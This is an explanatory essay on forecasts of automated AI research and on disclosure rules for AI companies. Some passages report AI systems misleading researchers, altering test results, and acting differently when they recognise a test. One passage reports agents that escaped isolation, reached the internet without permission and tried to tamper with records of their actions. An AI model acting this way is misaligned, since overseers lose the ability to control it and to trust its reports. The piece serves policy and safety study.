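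The "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 would still work under human supervision. The date is a target rather than a probability estimate, and ambitious targets can help a company attract staff and investors. OpenAI did meet its previous target, an AI research intern, though only by its own measurements.

Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations extend the recent trend in METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. Clark puts the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every three months, it would reach nearly four years of full-time work by June 2028. It would reach about nine months if it doubled every four months, and just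 over one month if it returned to the older doubling time of seven months. The forecast could therefore hold even if the trend slowed somewhat. But a model still fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research projects.

In METR's 2025 pilot survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. These answers predate most of the automation that laboratories reported in 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

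| Forecast | What it predicts | Method | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, 2025 | Threefold acceleration by 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Small survey | METR studies risks from AI |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coding: median mid-2028 | Model based on time horizons, plus judgement | Known for predicting rapid progress |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor: over 60% by the end of 2028 | Benchmarks and judgement | Co-founded Anthropic |
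| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Months-long research projects automated by mid-2028 | Extrapolation of time horizons | Some work at AI companies |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated researcher under supervision by March 2028 | Company target | Sells AI and raises money to build it |

These forecasts are less independent than they look. Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are among Chan's co-authors. Kokotajlo, Clark, and Chan and colleagues also all rely partly on METR's time horizon. If that measure overstates what AI can do in real research, all three forecasts could be too early.

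Later statements from OpenAI are vaguer about timing. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement. The forecast has no date, so nobody can prove it wrong. According to Infobae, one researcher in OpenAI's November report had no confidence that people would long keep their advantage in generating ideas.

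### From a forecast of automation to a forecast of acceleration

Full automation would make progress accelerate only if the returns to research effort, r, were above one and no other bottleneck intervened. Clark gives a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and Forethought put the odds that the software loop could then sustain acceleration at about 50%. If both estimates are right, there is about a 30% chance of full automation by that date followed by self-sustaining acceleration.

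A temporary acceleration is easier to achieve than a self-sustaining one. A company that suddenly acquired a vast AI workforce might make three years of progress in one year even if r were below one, and then slow down. That would probably meet the criterion in METR's survey question. The pace of progress could also triple before full automation, or because companies bought many more chips. An acceleration by 2029 would therefore not show that the acceleration could sustain itself.

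### Signs to watch

One useful sign is how much each gain in capability adds to a company's research effort. If r is about one, self-sustaining acceleration requires roughly 15% more effort per ECI point, so a model that scores three points higher than its predecessor would need to make research about 1.5 times as productive. A company could test this by giving the new model to randomly chosen teams and leaving the others with the old one. Gains above 15% per point over several releases would favour acceleration, while gains that stayed at 5% to 9% would count against it. The result could mislead if r were far from one, because the threshold would then be different.

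Asking researchers what they would give up is an easier way to estimate the gain. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of the team's headcount and 30% of its compute. Under Greenblatt's rule for labour and compute, the headcount answer implies that the agents make research 1.32 times as fast, and the compute answer implies 1.17 times. Both are well below the 2.1 that the rule gives for the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. But teams can do without people or chips for three months more easily than for a year, and the researchers may have assumed that they could still use older agents if they gave up the frontier ones.

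The split of research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour would help test these forecasts without relying on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. If AI labour rose to half of spending or more, that would support forecasts of acceleration. If it levelled off at a tenth while experiments took a growing share, that would suggest that compute for experiments was the bottleneck.

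The split of a company's spending between AI labour and experiments is more informative when prices change. If AI labour gets cheaper relative to experiments and its share of spending rises, the company is finding it easy to replace experiments with AI labour. If the share falls, the two are probably complements. Either result could mislead if companies spend carelessly on agents because the technology is new, or value the agents' work at the prices customers pay instead of what it costs to run them.

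A company could also track how much of its progress comes from ideas that AI originated. If AI systems regularly supplied the ideas behind the largest improvements, that would remove the main doubt about their research taste. If people still supplied nearly all such ideas after AI had taken over the coding and experiments, human judgement would remain a likely bottleneck.

Counting ideas would be a mistake, however. Suppose people contribute ten ideas that each raise efficiency by 20%, and AI systems contribute 90 that each raise it by 0.5%. AI then accounts for 90% of the ideas but only about a fifth of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Credit is also hard to assign when an idea emerges from a conversation. Companies could reduce this problem by recording where each idea came from before testing it, then measuring how much compute it saved.

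The most direct test is whether efficiency grows faster when compute stays fixed. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), but researchers had both better agents and more compute. To separate their effects, a company could give one team a fixed set of chips for both its experiments and its agents, then measure how long each doubling of efficiency took.

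Progressively shorter doubling times would favour self-sustaining acceleration, and longer ones would count against it. A slowdown would probably show up sooner than a modest acceleration. Under full automation, if λ is one and the first doubling takes four months, the third would take 7.2 months if r is 0.7, but 3.2 months if r is 1.2. Chance could easily account for the drop from four months to 3.2. The test would also mislead if the team got better models or ideas from colleagues who had more chips, or if it improved only small models.

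### Thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic's threshold applies when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it doesn't specify which years to use as the baseline. In a 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic used the average for 2018 to 2024, which it estimated at about 35-fold growth in effective compute per year. Two years of such growth would be more than 1,000-fold. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so two years at that pace would be only 100-fold. The two estimates may measure effective compute differently, but the choice of baseline could greatly change when Anthropic's precautions apply.

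In April 2025, OpenAI defined two levels of "AI self-improvement". A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A model could therefore be "High" while AI progress stayed steady, but the second test for "Critical" requires a fivefold acceleration.

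In July 2026 OpenAI found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. On 17 November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in which it found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. thezvi quotes this passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the same ratings. Astra was the first "High" model that OpenAI released to the public, but the company may have used an earlier one internally.

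OpenAI's tests included finding out why real research experiments had failed, writing faster code for its chips, and speeding up the training of a small language model. thezvi thought the tests gave an incomplete picture but were good enough when combined with experience of using the model. Infobae reports a survey that comes closer to the definition of "High", in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This is strong evidence that the model is useful, though the group was small and the question was hypothetical.

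The rating also shows that a general capability score may be a poor guide to research ability. thezvi notes that Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on OpenAI's version of the ECI, yet only Astra reached "High". Tests can also miss abilities if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

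### What disclosure is meant to prevent

Calls for disclosure come largely from people who fear that an acceleration would outpace efforts to manage it. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Faster AI progress could therefore help attackers sooner than defenders.

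Automated research could also make AI systems harder to control. OpenAI's threat analysis, as thezvi quotes it, describes a model that alters test results, produces unsuitable training data or misleads researchers about experiments. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, yet compromise later models. Sarma and colleagues add that an outsider could get the same result by compromising a research agent, because these agents have access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models.

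Small errors could also accumulate over many generations of models. Clark considers an alignment method (a way of getting a model to act as its developers intend) that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Real errors may not compound this way, since people or other AI systems could correct some of them.

The incident at Hugging Face shows that agents can already escape the limits their developers set. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions, according to Chan and colleagues.

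Chan and colleagues also fear that an intelligence explosion could let one company or government gain overwhelming power, because existing checks depend on nobody vastly out-thinking everyone else. They acknowledge that the harm might be smaller if AI becomes superhuman in narrow fields first, giving society more time to respond, if it speeds up safety research, or if the spread of AI capabilities helps preserve checks on power.

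### What companies would have to report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026 by Alan Chan, Rafi Padarath and colleagues, proposes measures that include the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. It recommends that companies and independent organisations track these measures, with support from governments. Unlike benchmarks, the measures would cover AI's effect on oversight as well as its abilities.

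In their September paper, Chan and colleagues go further and ask governments to consider mandatory reporting. Companies would provide data on bottlenecks, the extent of automation and the pace of progress, and explain how they supervise AI systems used in their own research and how they decide to use them more widely. Existing rules often don't cover internal use adequately or don't specify what companies must report. This is a large gap, because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it.

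Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside evaluators test models before companies use them internally, or that companies host permanent auditors. They compare this to American nuclear and banking supervision. The requirements would be strictest for companies whose AI systems are among the best at research.

OpenAI also supports mandatory disclosure. In its November report, it repeated that laboratories should have to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, but said that its own reporting did not mean it intended to pursue full self-improvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe.

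### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Reporting could take up researchers' time, especially if they had to record how they spent each day or where every idea came from. The burden would be heaviest for small companies, which is one reason to limit the strictest rules to leading laboratories. Much of the other information should be easy to collect, because companies already keep records of spending, chip use and agents' activity.

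A stronger objection is that a detailed breakdown of spending could help rivals work out a company's strategy, and evidence of a coming acceleration might lead them to take more risks to catch up. Chan and colleagues propose reporting to governments and auditors, which would protect some commercial secrets but leave the public relying on those bodies' judgement. Such reporting could also give governments information that they might abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

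Companies could manipulate the indicators. A company approaching a threshold that requires expensive safeguards would have a reason to understate how much AI speeds up its research, and could do so by recording the cost of research agents as product spending. A company seeking investment would have a reason to exaggerate, and could give agents easy tasks to raise their success rate. Using several indicators would make this harder, because a false claim about automation would also have to match the spending records and the pace of progress.

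Outside assessors could check such claims if they had enough access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The pilot is meant to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it may not produce the figures on spending and research productivity that would show whether progress is accelerating.
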